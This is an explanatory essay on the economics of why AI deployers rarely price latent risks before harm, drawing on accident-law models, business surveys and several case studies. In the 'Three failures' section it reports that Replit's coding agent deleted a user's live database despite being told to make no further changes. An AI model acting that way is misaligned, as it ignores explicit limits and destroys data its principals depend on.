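# Why companies that deploy AI rarely price latent risks until harm occurs

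## Deployers, latent risks and the cost of precaution

An organisation that puts artificial intelligence into its products or operations, such as a bank, hospital or travel agency, is a deployer. It often uses a model from a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains general AI models and supplies them to others. The deployer gets the model's abilities without the expense of training it, but also takes on its faults, including some that nobody has found yet. A latent risk is a chance of harm that is already present in a system in use but has not yet caused visible damage. On one view of the AI market, deployers seldom spend money on latent risks, insure against them or consider them when choosing suppliers until something goes wrong. Whether that is true, and why it might be, depends on each company's position in the supply chain, the kind of harm and how much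 a sensible firm would spend on such risks.

### From the model provider to the customer

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the industry as a network of organisations. One organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream. Chipmakers are far upstream, followed by cloud companies, model providers, firms that build applications, and finally the businesses and consumers who use those applications. Starting from 36 large model providers, the researchers used news articles, press releases and company blogs to trace links among about 9,700 organisations. Many companies hold several positions in the chain at once. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot.

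*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of several competing travel agencies that each set up a customer service chatbot. They pay a provider for access to the underlying AI model and can train it further on their own data. If a chatbot answers a customer's question about cancelling a booking with legal advice it is not qualified to give, the agency's reputation suffers. In the basic version of Tsoy's model, the provider bears none of that damage because it does not fully control what the agencies do with the AI model once they have access. The customer who acted on the advice chose neither the AI model nor its safeguards.

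Real firms also rely on outside suppliers for AI. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two companies that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. UK financial firms rely on third parties more heavily for their most important AI systems. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms listed, but 53% of those that the firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024.

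European law divides the supply chain a little differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the provider of a general model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer of that system. Under the Act, a software house that builds a travel chatbot on someone else's model would be a system provider, and the agency that installs it would be a deployer. If the agency changed the chatbot's intended purpose so that it became a high-risk system, the agency would become a provider itself. The distinction matters less for the economics of latent risk, because the software house and the agency both depend on a model they did not train, and "deployer" in the wider sense covers them both.

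### Small errors, slow harms and disasters

The travel chatbot can do harm in ways that differ a good deal in what the agency will notice.

Some errors are frequent and small, as when a travel agency's chatbot gets a baggage allowance wrong, the customer complains and the agency pays a refund. Tsoy confines the analysis to lower-impact errors like these and assumes that their number grows in proportion to how much the firms use the model, which makes them a running cost. A manager can add up the refunds and compare the total with the price of a fix. The claim that deployers ignore latent risk is least plausible for these errors, which do not stay latent for long.

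Other harms are delayed or diffuse. Suppose the chatbot understates customers' refund rights, and 20,000 people each lose $50 without ever finding out. They lose a million dollars in total, but nobody complains, and the agency may even be better off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. More experience with the chatbot will not help, because the firm that could prevent the loss never bears it.

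Tail risks combine a low probability with a very large loss. If the agency lets the chatbot open every customer's passport and payment records, an attacker may find a way to extract them through it. The size of such a loss depends heavily on what the firm has connected the system to. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) points out that a narrow tool working on restricted data adds little exposure, while broad access and delegated authority increase the damage from a breach. Bengio and colleagues observe that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, so many firms can suffer losses at once. The agency would certainly notice a breach on this scale, unlike the unpaid refunds, but it will probably never happen. If the chance is 0.5% a year, a firm that takes no precautions will get through ten years without an incident about 95% of the time.

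### What it means to price a risk

The expected loss from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size. A firm prices a risk when the expected loss changes what the firm does, such as which supplier it picks, how much it pays, how long it tests or whether it deploys the system. Precaution is anything costly that makes the harm less likely or less severe.

The usual benchmark comes from the economics of accident law. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out in its simplest form. Let *x* be the amount spent on precaution, *p*(*x*) the probability of harm given that spending, and *L* the size of the harm. The best choice of *x* is the one that makes

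*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

as small as possible. The first term is the bill for precaution and the second is the expected loss that remains after paying it. Shavell assumes that each further dollar of precaution lowers the probability by less than the one before. The rule is therefore to keep spending while another dollar takes more than a dollar off the expected loss, and then to stop.

For example, a large travel agency might run a chatbot with a 0.5% chance each year of a breach that does $40 million of harm. The expected loss is 0.005 × $40 million, or $200,000 a year. The agency could spend $60,000 a year to hire outside testers and restrict the records that the chatbot can open. Together, these measures would halve the chance of a breach to 0.25% and the expected loss to $100,000. The precaution is worth buying because the agency's total expected cost, including the $60,000, would fall from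 $200,000 to $160,000 a year.

Now suppose a second $60,000 would halve the chance again. It would reduce expected losses by only $50,000 and raise the total cost to $170,000, so the agency should stop after the first round. It then knowingly accepts a 1-in-400 chance each year of losing $40 million. A firm can price a risk correctly and still suffer the harm, so an accident alone is poor evidence of carelessness.

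*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) applied the same reasoning to a single firm protecting its data. It showed that, for two broad classes of function linking spending to the probability of a breach, the best level of spending never exceeds 37% of the expected loss. Maryland Smith Research (2026) still recommends the figure to executives as a budgeting guide. For the travel agency, the limit would be 37% of $200,000, or $74,000, which is more than the $60,000 precaution costs. But the limit applies to spending that a firm can adjust smoothly. An all-or-nothing precaution that cost $90,000 and halved the chance of the loss would exceed the limit and still be worth buying.

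These calculations rest on two assumptions. The first is that the firm bears the whole loss. Shavell's *L* is the harm to the victims, and an injurer minimises the same total cost as society if the law makes the injurer pay for all of that harm. Gordon and Loeb count only the firm's own losses. The two losses are equal only when the agency pays the full $40 million.

The other assumption is risk neutrality, which means treating a 0.5% chance of losing $40 million as no worse than a certain loss of $200,000. Gordon and Loeb leave catastrophic losses out of their model because they think the assumption is unrealistic for them. Owners who would bear a ruinous loss in full might reasonably pay more for precaution than the formula recommends, so it is only a starting point for the worst tail risks.

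A firm can also take precautions by limiting how it deploys AI, which need not appear in a safety budget. An agency that keeps its chatbot away from passport records, for example, has priced the risk without any safety spending. In Choi's model, a firm decides together how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. The probability of a breach is α/(α + *d*), where α is the scope of deployment and *d* is security spending, so wider use raises the risk unless security spending keeps up. The model assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access before they have the controls to contain them, so the damage from a breach grows with capability as well as scope. Where potential losses are high, the firm's best response to a more capable system can be to deploy it less. Shavell makes the general point that how often to do a risky activity is a separate choice from how carefully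 to do it, and that the expected harm should bear on both.

### When the right amount is nothing

Small changes can reverse the conclusion about the $60,000 precaution. Each row after the first changes one number and keeps the others the same.

| Case | Yearly chance | Harm | Cut in the chance | Yearly cost | Expected saving | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 0.5% | $40 million | half | $60,000 | $100,000 | yes |
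| Rarer harm | 0.2% | $40 million | half | $60,000 | $40,000 | no |
| Smaller harm | 0.5% | $20 million | half | $60,000 | $50,000 | no |
| Weaker precaution | 0.5% | $40 million | a quarter | $60,000 | $50,000 | no |
| Dearer precaution | 0.5% | $40 million | half | $120,000 | $100,000 | no |

With the other figures unchanged, the precaution stops being worth its cost if the yearly chance of harm is below 0.3%, the harm is below $24 million, the precaution cuts the chance by less than 30%, or it costs more than $100,000. In any of these cases, the agency should spend nothing and accept the risk unless a cheaper precaution is available. Gordon and Loeb reach a similar conclusion for information security, where very low vulnerability justifies little or no spending. Under some assumptions, very high vulnerability also justifies little or no spending, because protection then costs too much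 for what it achieves.

This makes the claim about deployers harder to test. A firm that spends nothing on a latent risk may be neglecting it, or may have calculated that no precaution is worth the price. The claim is interesting only if deployers pass up precautions that are worth buying. It would be weaker if deployers that had never had an accident still paid for testing, paid more for a safer model, bought insurance or kept AI out of dangerous tasks, and did more of this where more was at stake. An agency would support the claim if it turned down the $60,000 precaution for years and then bought it the month after a rival's breach, though its own odds had not changed. Even then, the agency may have learned from the breach that the yearly chance was nearer 1% than 0.2%, in which case buying late was a reasonable response to new information.

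The British survey offers evidence for both sides. Some 40% of respondents named information security and operational resilience as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, according to Wraight, which suggests that worry about harm does prevent or delay some purchases. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) adds that no more than 9% of firms expected to let AI agents, systems that can act as well as answer, take actions such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting plans for the coming year. That looks like the restraint Choi describes. On the other hand, 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, while only around half reported ongoing monitoring, which costs more than writing a policy. Yet firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly material, and for many of the others monitoring might not be worth the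 cost. The sample is also limited to 196 financial firms, 105 of which answered in full, and banks and insurers answer to regulators in a way that travel agencies do not.

If deployers do pass up worthwhile precautions, there are several possible reasons. Managers may underestimate the probability, as people can with rare events they have never lived through, and anyone who believes the yearly chance is under 0.3% will turn down the agency's precaution. The firm may expect to bear only part of the loss, and if it would bear less than $24 million of the $40 million, spending the $60,000 is not worthwhile for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) considers the extreme case, arguing that when nobody pays for unverified failures, spending on verification falls towards the minimum feasible level. Deployers may also lack information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that users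 know best what a failure would cost them but may not know the failure modes identified further up the chain, so the deployer has a fair idea of *L* while those upstream have better evidence about *p*. An insurer that charges the same premium with or without the precaution removes much of the reason to take it. Each firm may also rely on the others. In the British survey, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for third-party systems. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an extreme case in which investors in AI capacity allow for their exposure to an economy-wide loss but treat its probability as given, because no single investor is large enough to change it. Although together they do change it, none has a private reason to pay to reduce it.

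## What companies do before and after an AI failure

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a weaker version of the claim that companies deploying AI rarely account for latent risks until harm occurs. Many take precautions before a failure, but mostly against errors their staff can already see. They report concern and policies much more often than working controls. It is hard to say how much they neglect because the surveys differ so much in whom they covered and what they counted as a failure.

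### How many deployers have already suffered harm

To learn whether companies wait for harm before they price AI risks, researchers need to find companies that have not yet suffered any. Estimates of the share of companies in that group range from almost none to nearly all.

The low estimate of harm comes from McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), based on a survey of about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. About 8% said their organisation had had an AI incident, the same share as a year earlier. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results in more detail. An incident had to involve real harm, such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, a breach of legal rights or damage to property, and 87% of organisations said they had had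 none.

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) got almost the opposite answer in an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Of these, 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% put the losses above $1 million. But EY counted a wider range of problems, most commonly non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). TechDefused's *AI has gone corporate but it's still not pulling its weight* describes a survey with a result between these two. More than half of its respondents had seen at least one negative consequence from AI, most often inaccuracy.

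EY and McKinsey both sell advice on managing AI, so neither is disinterested, but the definitions probably explain most of the difference. The definitions also affect how the other survey answers should be interpreted. If only 8% of organisations have had an incident, any precaution that most of them take must usually have been taken before one. But if 99% have already lost money, there are hardly any companies left in which to observe what deployers do before a loss.

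### Concern, policies and controls

McKinsey asked organisations which AI risks they considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. The table gives some of the answers that Stanford HAI published.

| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
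| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 |

The gap is smallest for inaccuracy, which anyone who uses a chatbot for a week will encounter, and largest for AI systems taking unintended actions, which most companies have yet to experience. This roughly fits the claim. But the share of organisations mitigating inaccuracy rose by 16 percentage points in a year, and the share mitigating cyber risk rose by 8, while the share that had an incident did not change. Most of the organisations that added these precautions therefore cannot have been reacting to a serious incident of their own.

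The meaning of "actively mitigated" is less clear. A company could say it mitigates a risk whether it employs a team of testers or only adds a line of small print under the chat window. Some of the gaps may also be sensible, where no precaution is worth the cost.

Spending figures would be better evidence, and some are available. Among organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41% told McKinsey that they expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, according to Stanford HAI. Most of those with under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. This spending covers specialist staff and technical systems, but also lawyers, whose work may protect the company without making an accident less likely. The figures are also expected budgets rather than actual spending. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is less than 0.1% of revenue. Whether that is too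 little depends on the expected loss, which the survey did not measure.

EY found that the average company had put seven of ten responsible-AI measures in place, and that fewer than 2% of respondents had no plans to adopt the rest. When EY asked the executives to pick the right controls for five AI-related risks, only 12% chose correctly on average, compared with 11% of chief risk officers. CIO Dive adds that companies with a defined set of responsible-AI principles reported 30% fewer risks. The principles may reduce risks, or well-run companies may both write principles and avoid trouble.

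The best sample comes from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), sponsored by the UK government, which has no product to sell. The polling company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage the risks from AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans to.

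The 24% includes companies that are only considering AI and have little to secure yet, so it understates what users do. But businesses that had already adopted AI tools made up 21% of the whole sample, and even if they included every business with security practices, only about 35% of them would have had any. This is well below McKinsey's 61% for cyber risk. Most British businesses are very small, and McKinsey questioned people who work on AI risk or investment, so it was likely to miss companies where nobody does.

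Companies with more at stake seem to take more precautions. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports another McKinsey survey, of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Ninety-two respondents came from organisations that owed at least 5% of their operating profit to AI. These organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be expanding their use of AI agents in most business functions. They were also much more likely to be working to reduce the risk of unauthorised or unintended actions, and the gap between them and other organisations was larger for this risk than for any other in the table. This looks like pricing latent risk, but the group is small and the survey cannot show whether the precautions came before or after the first mishap.

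### Plans and controls after a breach

The most direct evidence that companies now act before harm comes from IBM (2026), which sponsors a yearly study of data breaches by the research firm Ponemon Institute. Ponemon studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, and 64% planned to spend more on security as a result. In May 2026, 456 of them answered a second survey, and 85% said they planned to increase security spending after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in a cyberattack. Learning about a future threat apparently led a larger share to plan more spending than their own breach had.

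The comparison is weaker than it looks because every organisation in the second survey had already had a breach, so none was acting before its first loss. The survey also recorded plans rather than completed actions. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* points out that IBM sells the kinds of security product that the findings favour.

AI controls seem to have become less common among breached companies. IBM (2025) found that 63% of breached organisations had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. The figure was 68% the following year, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, and the share that required the IT department to approve AI before deployment had fallen from 45% to 38%. Of the six governance controls that Ponemon measured in both years, five had become less common, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without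 control*. Each year's study covers a new set of breached companies, so individual companies may not have dropped any controls. Still, these figures show no sign that two years of publicity about AI risk had improved controls among breached companies.

British businesses often respond to a cyber breach with cheap measures. The UK government found that 61% of those that had noticed a breach or attack acted to prevent another, most commonly through training or other changes involving staff. Doing nothing can be reasonable, as the median cost of the most disruptive incident was zero. Interviewees also said that well-publicised attacks on other companies had made cyber risk a higher priority. Even so, the share of businesses that trained their staff stayed at 19%, though the share using two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, rose from 40% to 47%.

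### AI risk in annual filings

Listed American companies must describe their most significant risks each year in a filing called a 10-K. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings for AI-related terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About 26% mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

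The researchers then read 444 statements about AI risk from 50 companies. The most common concerns were legal and competitive, including the cost of new rules and the fear of falling behind rivals. Companies also mentioned cyberattacks, privacy and unreliable systems, but often in standard wording, with little detail about how they were addressing these risks. One exception was the IT services company Cognizant, which told investors that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias needs significant investment and could reduce its profit margins.

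Nobody seems to have established whether companies that disclose more also take more precautions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not measure precaution, and there are good reasons to expect only a loose connection. A sentence in a filing is easy to add and may help in court if shareholders later complain that they had no warning. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the filings, has also pressed companies to be more candid about AI. The tenfold rise is therefore poor evidence that companies price a risk before it hurts them, though it does show that they can name one.

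### Buyers and shareholders

If deployers priced latent risk, some of them would pay more for a safer model or leave a provider whose model had a bad record. There is almost no published evidence on whether they do either. A proper test would compare what similar customers pay for models with different safety records, or track customer contracts after a provider disclosed a serious flaw.

The nearest substitute is evidence on how companies buy software in general. In the UK government's survey, 22% of businesses gave cyber security a large role when they bought new software. Another 38% said it was not a major concern because they bought from established companies, and 12% did not consider it at all. Relying on a well-known name takes less effort than checking the product, and well-known suppliers have a reputation to protect, but this will not help a buyer choose between two famous AI companies.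 One medium-sized business told the interviewers that it had noticed its new customer database lacked multi-factor authentication, raised the point and bought it anyway.

Large businesses behave differently, using their purchasing power before a loss occurs. Security played a large role in software purchases at 69% of them, and the share that required suppliers to hold a security certificate or similar accreditation rose from 21% to 41% in a year. One property company had begun to require a certificate that involves an outside audit, because it did not trust suppliers to assess themselves. The sample included only 155 large businesses, so the exact figures are uncertain. It is also unclear whether these buyers would do the same for an AI model's behaviour, for which no equally familiar certificate exists.

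Price affects how companies use AI. About one in five respondents to the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of it. Those organisations would be reluctant to choose a safer but more expensive model, because they would pay the higher bill every month to guard against a breach that may never happen.

Shareholders could also put pressure on companies that deploy AI by marking down their shares after failures. Researchers have long used event studies to measure how share prices react to product recalls, but comparable work on AI incidents seems to be missing. The existing studies look at news about what AI can do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares the returns of shares that are more and less sensitive to AI developments in the days around major model releases. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines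 announcements about AI agents and finds that share prices fell most at companies whose revenues the technology most directly threatens, though it describes the result as exploratory. Investors evidently reprice companies on AI news, but these studies don't show whether they would mark down a bank for a chatbot's mistake.

Such a study would be hard to run even with more incidents. AI's part in a failure often comes out after the failure, so the first fall in a share price may have nothing to do with AI. The theft from Binance in October 2026 is an example.

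### Three failures

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. By Binance's own account, the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and then one of the company's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). These steps helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames staff who let AI write their software.

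Much of the danger to Binance was already known. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. The attackers got in through a developer's computer at a software supplier. The attackers at Binance also used the company's own AI tools, according to a security expert in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Binance then rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials linked to the affected engineers, Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*. It is too soon to know whether the changes will last.

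Binance also said that it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by October 31. If it used its own money, it bore most of the loss, and the case does not fit well with the usual explanation that deployers neglect risks because the losses fall on others. The theft alone also does not prove neglect, since nobody outside Binance knows what it had spent on protecting the tool.

The consulting firm Deloitte had a much smaller failure with a more obvious remedy. In October 2025 its Australian business agreed to repay the final instalment of a government contract worth about A$440,000, after an academic noticed that its report cited research that did not exist. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that the team had used an OpenAI model. Invented references were already a well-known problem, and American courts had been fining lawyers for them since 2023. Someone could have found the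 ones in this report in an afternoon by searching online. A month later journalists found false citations in a report by Deloitte's Canadian business, but the business had delivered that report in May, so the discovery doesn't show whether the firm became more careful after the refund.

The third case involves Replit, which sells a coding agent built on other companies' models. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the service and had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin restored it, so the lasting damage was small. Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the service would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, which software teams had done by hand for decades. This change is more likely to last than a new staff policy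 because it is part of the product and customers don't have to remember it.

Deloitte and Replit come closest to fitting the claim, because both had a cheap, well-known precaution available and adopted something like it only after a public embarrassment. Binance is harder to judge, because its attackers spent months on the attack and might have found another way in.

### Companies that held back

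Other companies acted before they had a failure. JPMorgan Chase restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023, reportedly without any incident of its own. Samsung imposed a similar restriction a few months later, after engineers had pasted confidential source code into the chatbot. Of the two, only Samsung fits the claim that companies rarely account for latent risks until harm occurs.

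Many companies may be showing the same restraint as JPMorgan. In McKinsey's survey of 500 organisations, 62% named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to using AI agents at full scale, compared with 38% each for technical limitations and regulation. Only 8% had had an incident, and 5% did not know whether they had. If the same people answered both questions, at least 49% of organisations had these concerns without reporting an incident. A company that delays using agents gives up whatever they would have earned, so it is paying for safety. One small British utility or manufacturing business told government interviewers that its only AI was a tightly restricted chatbot on its website, and that it would not rush into anything more.

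Companies may be becoming less restrained. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at large companies reported expanding their use of agents by mid-2026, up from 27% a year earlier. This would not be a concern if controls had kept pace, and there is some evidence that they have. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports a World Economic Forum survey of 804 executives, officials and academics in which nearly twice as many as the year before had a process for assessing the security of AI tools.

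Much of the best contrary evidence comes from regulated industries. Financial companies were among the most advanced in McKinsey's survey, and the Bank of England's survey found that British financial firms have mostly kept AI agents away from trades and payments. Some healthcare organisations told the UK government's interviewers that they examine their suppliers every year. American bank supervisors told banks in 2011 to validate models before using them, including those they buy from outside.

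This shows that deployers can take precautions in advance, but not that the market made them do it. When McKinsey asked what influenced decisions about responsible AI, 60% of organisations named the EU's data protection law and 43% its AI Act. Only 12% said that no regulation or standard had influenced them.

### The failures that never happened

Case histories make deployers look more careless than they are, because they leave out companies whose precautions worked. Suppose 1,000 travel agencies run chatbots that, without precautions, each have a 0.5% chance of a serious breach per year. 600 of the agencies buy a precaution that cuts the chance by 90%, and the other 400 buy nothing. Over ten years, the expected number of breaches is 3 among the first group and 20 among the second. A journalist who investigated all 23 would find that 87% happened at agencies without the precaution, even though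 60% of all the agencies had bought it.

Studies of breached companies have the same problem, because they cannot show how common neglect is unless someone also studies the companies that escaped. Callahan, in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, reports from IBM's 2026 study that 92% of organisations with AI-related breaches lacked basic access controls. If such controls cut the chance of a breach by 90%, and the companies were otherwise alike, a 92% share among victims would mean that only about 53% of all companies lacked them. If the controls halved the chance, about 85% of all companies would have to lack them.

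Surveys of AI users also miss any companies that rejected AI as too risky. The UK government asked about AI security only at businesses that were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Another 19% said that they might adopt AI but had no plans to, and 45% said that it was not relevant to them. Any of these businesses that had decided against AI because of its risks had fully accounted for them, but would not be counted among the careful companies.

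Tracking what the same companies spend each year, before and after their own incidents and their rivals', would provide better evidence. Ponemon did part of this by returning to the companies in its breach study, but it asked what they planned to spend rather than what they actually spent.

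## How managers judge rare events they have not experienced

A travel agency that has run its chatbot for ten years without a breach has learned only a little about the risk of one. If its managers treat that record as proof of safety, they will turn down precautions worth buying. Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of mistake in students, homeowners and, more recently, company managers. Hardly any of their research concerns AI, so it shows how people tend to handle rare events but not how many AI deployers do the same.

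### Reading the odds and learning from experience

People can learn about a risk from a description or from their own experience. For example, a parent might read that a vaccine causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000, while a doctor might have given it for years and never seen a seizure. The two may disagree about the vaccine even though both have their facts right.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared choices based on stated probabilities with choices based on experience. They asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles for small sums. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before making the one choice that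 counted.

One of the six pairs resembles a decision about precaution. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble lost 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss was slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across all six pairs, the groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learned from experience gave the rare outcome too little weight. Hertwig and colleagues say only that people chose "as if" they did this, because the researchers inferred the weights from choices and did not ask anyone for a probability.

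Part of the explanation is that the students stopped early, after a median of 15 clicks per pair. On average, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the pair with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. The students also gave more weight to recent clicks, which were unlikely to include a rare outcome. The later half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, and the earlier half predicted 59%.

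A deployer is usually in the same position as the students with the buttons, because no one tells it the yearly chance that its chatbot will cause a breach.

### Small samples or poor judgement

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that the students had judged sensibly from unlucky samples. According to prospect theory, the standard psychological account of choice under risk, people give small stated probabilities more weight than they deserve. Fox and Hadar used the original data to check how often the theory predicted the choices of students who had clicked. It was right 27% of the time when they applied it to the true probabilities, and 69% of the time when they applied it to the frequencies each student had seen. The second figure was slightly higher than the one for students who had read the odds. In a new experiment, 46 students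 also estimated the probabilities, and their estimates followed what they had seen very closely.

If this is the whole explanation, managers need better information but make few mistakes in using what they have. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, added that the gap between the two kinds of decision depends largely on whether people know which outcomes are possible. An agency that has never imagined a customer tricking its chatbot into revealing someone else's passport cannot estimate the probability of it happening.

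Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tried to remove the sampling problem by having some of 121 students draw all 100 balls in each of two boxes, so that nobody could miss the rare ball or see it too seldom. Even so, only 38% of these students chose the box with the rare prize, compared with 56% of students who had read the odds.

A smaller experiment by Barron and Ursino gives more reason to doubt that awareness of a risk leads to precaution. Twenty-four students each chose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. After each choice they saw the results of both options. In the second half, they overestimated the chance of the large loss, putting it at 27% on average, but still took the gamble 80% of the time. At 27% the gamble would lose 5.4 points on average, so by their own estimates they should have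 taken the certain loss. The sample was small, and some students may have disliked a certain loss enough to gamble on avoiding it. But the pattern resembles the company surveys in which more managers call a risk relevant than do anything about it.

The fullest test so far gives more support to Fox and Hadar. In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) separated four possible causes in an experiment with 198 people: unrepresentative samples, dislike of unknown odds, the way people receive the information, and memory. The overall gap was about 9 percentage points, close to the average in earlier research and far below the 36 points in Haifa. Only unrepresentative samples, in which people saw the rare outcome too seldom, had a clear effect of their own. When people saw rare outcomes as often as the odds implied, they generally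 gave those outcomes too much weight, whether they had read about them or drawn cards. The experiment also found some sign of a further gap when people had to remember their draws without a record.

So a manager who knew the true odds might well spend too much on precautions. But none of these experiments used a probability below 2.5%, and a deployer's worst risks may be much rarer.

### A harmless decade

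The sampling problem grows as events become rarer. Suppose 1,000 agencies each face a 0.5% yearly chance of a breach. After ten years, about 951 will have had none, and managers who relied only on their own agency's record would put the chance at zero. About 48 will have had one, and their managers would, by the same method, put the chance at 10% a year, which is 20 times too high. The average of the estimates across all the agencies is about right, but hardly any single agency has a useful one.

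Few managers would conclude that the chance is exactly zero. But if they acted on a fifth of the true probability, or 0.1% a year, they would expect to lose $40,000 a year from a $40 million breach. A precaution that halved the chance would appear to save only $20,000, so they would refuse to pay $60,000 for it. Even an underestimate of a little over 40% would take them below the 0.3% break-even point.

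Falling estimates are not necessarily a mistake, because a careful manager should also learn from quiet years. The usual standard is Bayesian learning, in which people start with an estimate and revise it according to how much evidence they already had. Suppose the manager's starting estimate is worth *n* years of records containing *a* breaches. After *t* more years with *S* breaches, the new estimate is

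(*a* + *S*)/(*n* + *t*).

Two managers can both start at 0.5% and then learn at very different speeds.

| Starting estimate is worth | At the start | After ten years without a breach | After a breach in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years of records | 0.5% | 0.48% | 1.0% |
| 20 years of records | 0.5% | 0.33% | 5.2% |

The manager with 200 years of records should keep paying for the precaution through 133 harmless years. The manager with 20 years of records can reasonably stop paying after 14 harmless years, and can just as reasonably spend heavily after a single breach. A third manager, who began with an estimate of 0.2% based on equally little evidence, could reasonably spend nothing until a breach and then spend heavily.

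To show that people neglect rare events, researchers need cases where people had good evidence all along and still reacted only to the latest event. Natural disasters come close, because the records often go back decades.

### Flood insurance after the flood

American homeowners decide every year whether to buy flood insurance. Almost all of it comes from a federal programme that does not raise a home's premium after a flood, and owners can consult official flood-risk maps. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, examined how insurance purchases changed after 643 floods serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration between 1990 and 2007. In communities that flooded, the number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked at 9% above its earlier level a year later. The increase then shrank and was no longer statistically detectable after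 nine years.

The 9% is a relative increase, so a community with 100 insured homes would have gained nine more. Most uninsured owners stayed uninsured even after a flood. Some may have been right not to buy insurance, because most policies cost 30% to 40% more than the programme's estimate of expected damage. The rise and fall in coverage is difficult to defend. Gallagher assumed that the underlying danger was constant, which fitted the official view and the flood records. A new flood added very little to what those records already showed.

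When Gallagher simulated Bayesian homeowners who knew about every flood since 1958, their insurance purchases rose less after a flood and fell back more slowly than in the real data. The simulation fitted better when homeowners gave less weight to older floods. It also fitted better when they knew only about floods since they had moved to the area, with about 5.5% of residents new each year. The evidence that migration explains the pattern is mixed. Insurance purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, but counties with more migration did not show a larger jump. Companies could forget in a similar way when the staff who handled an incident leave.

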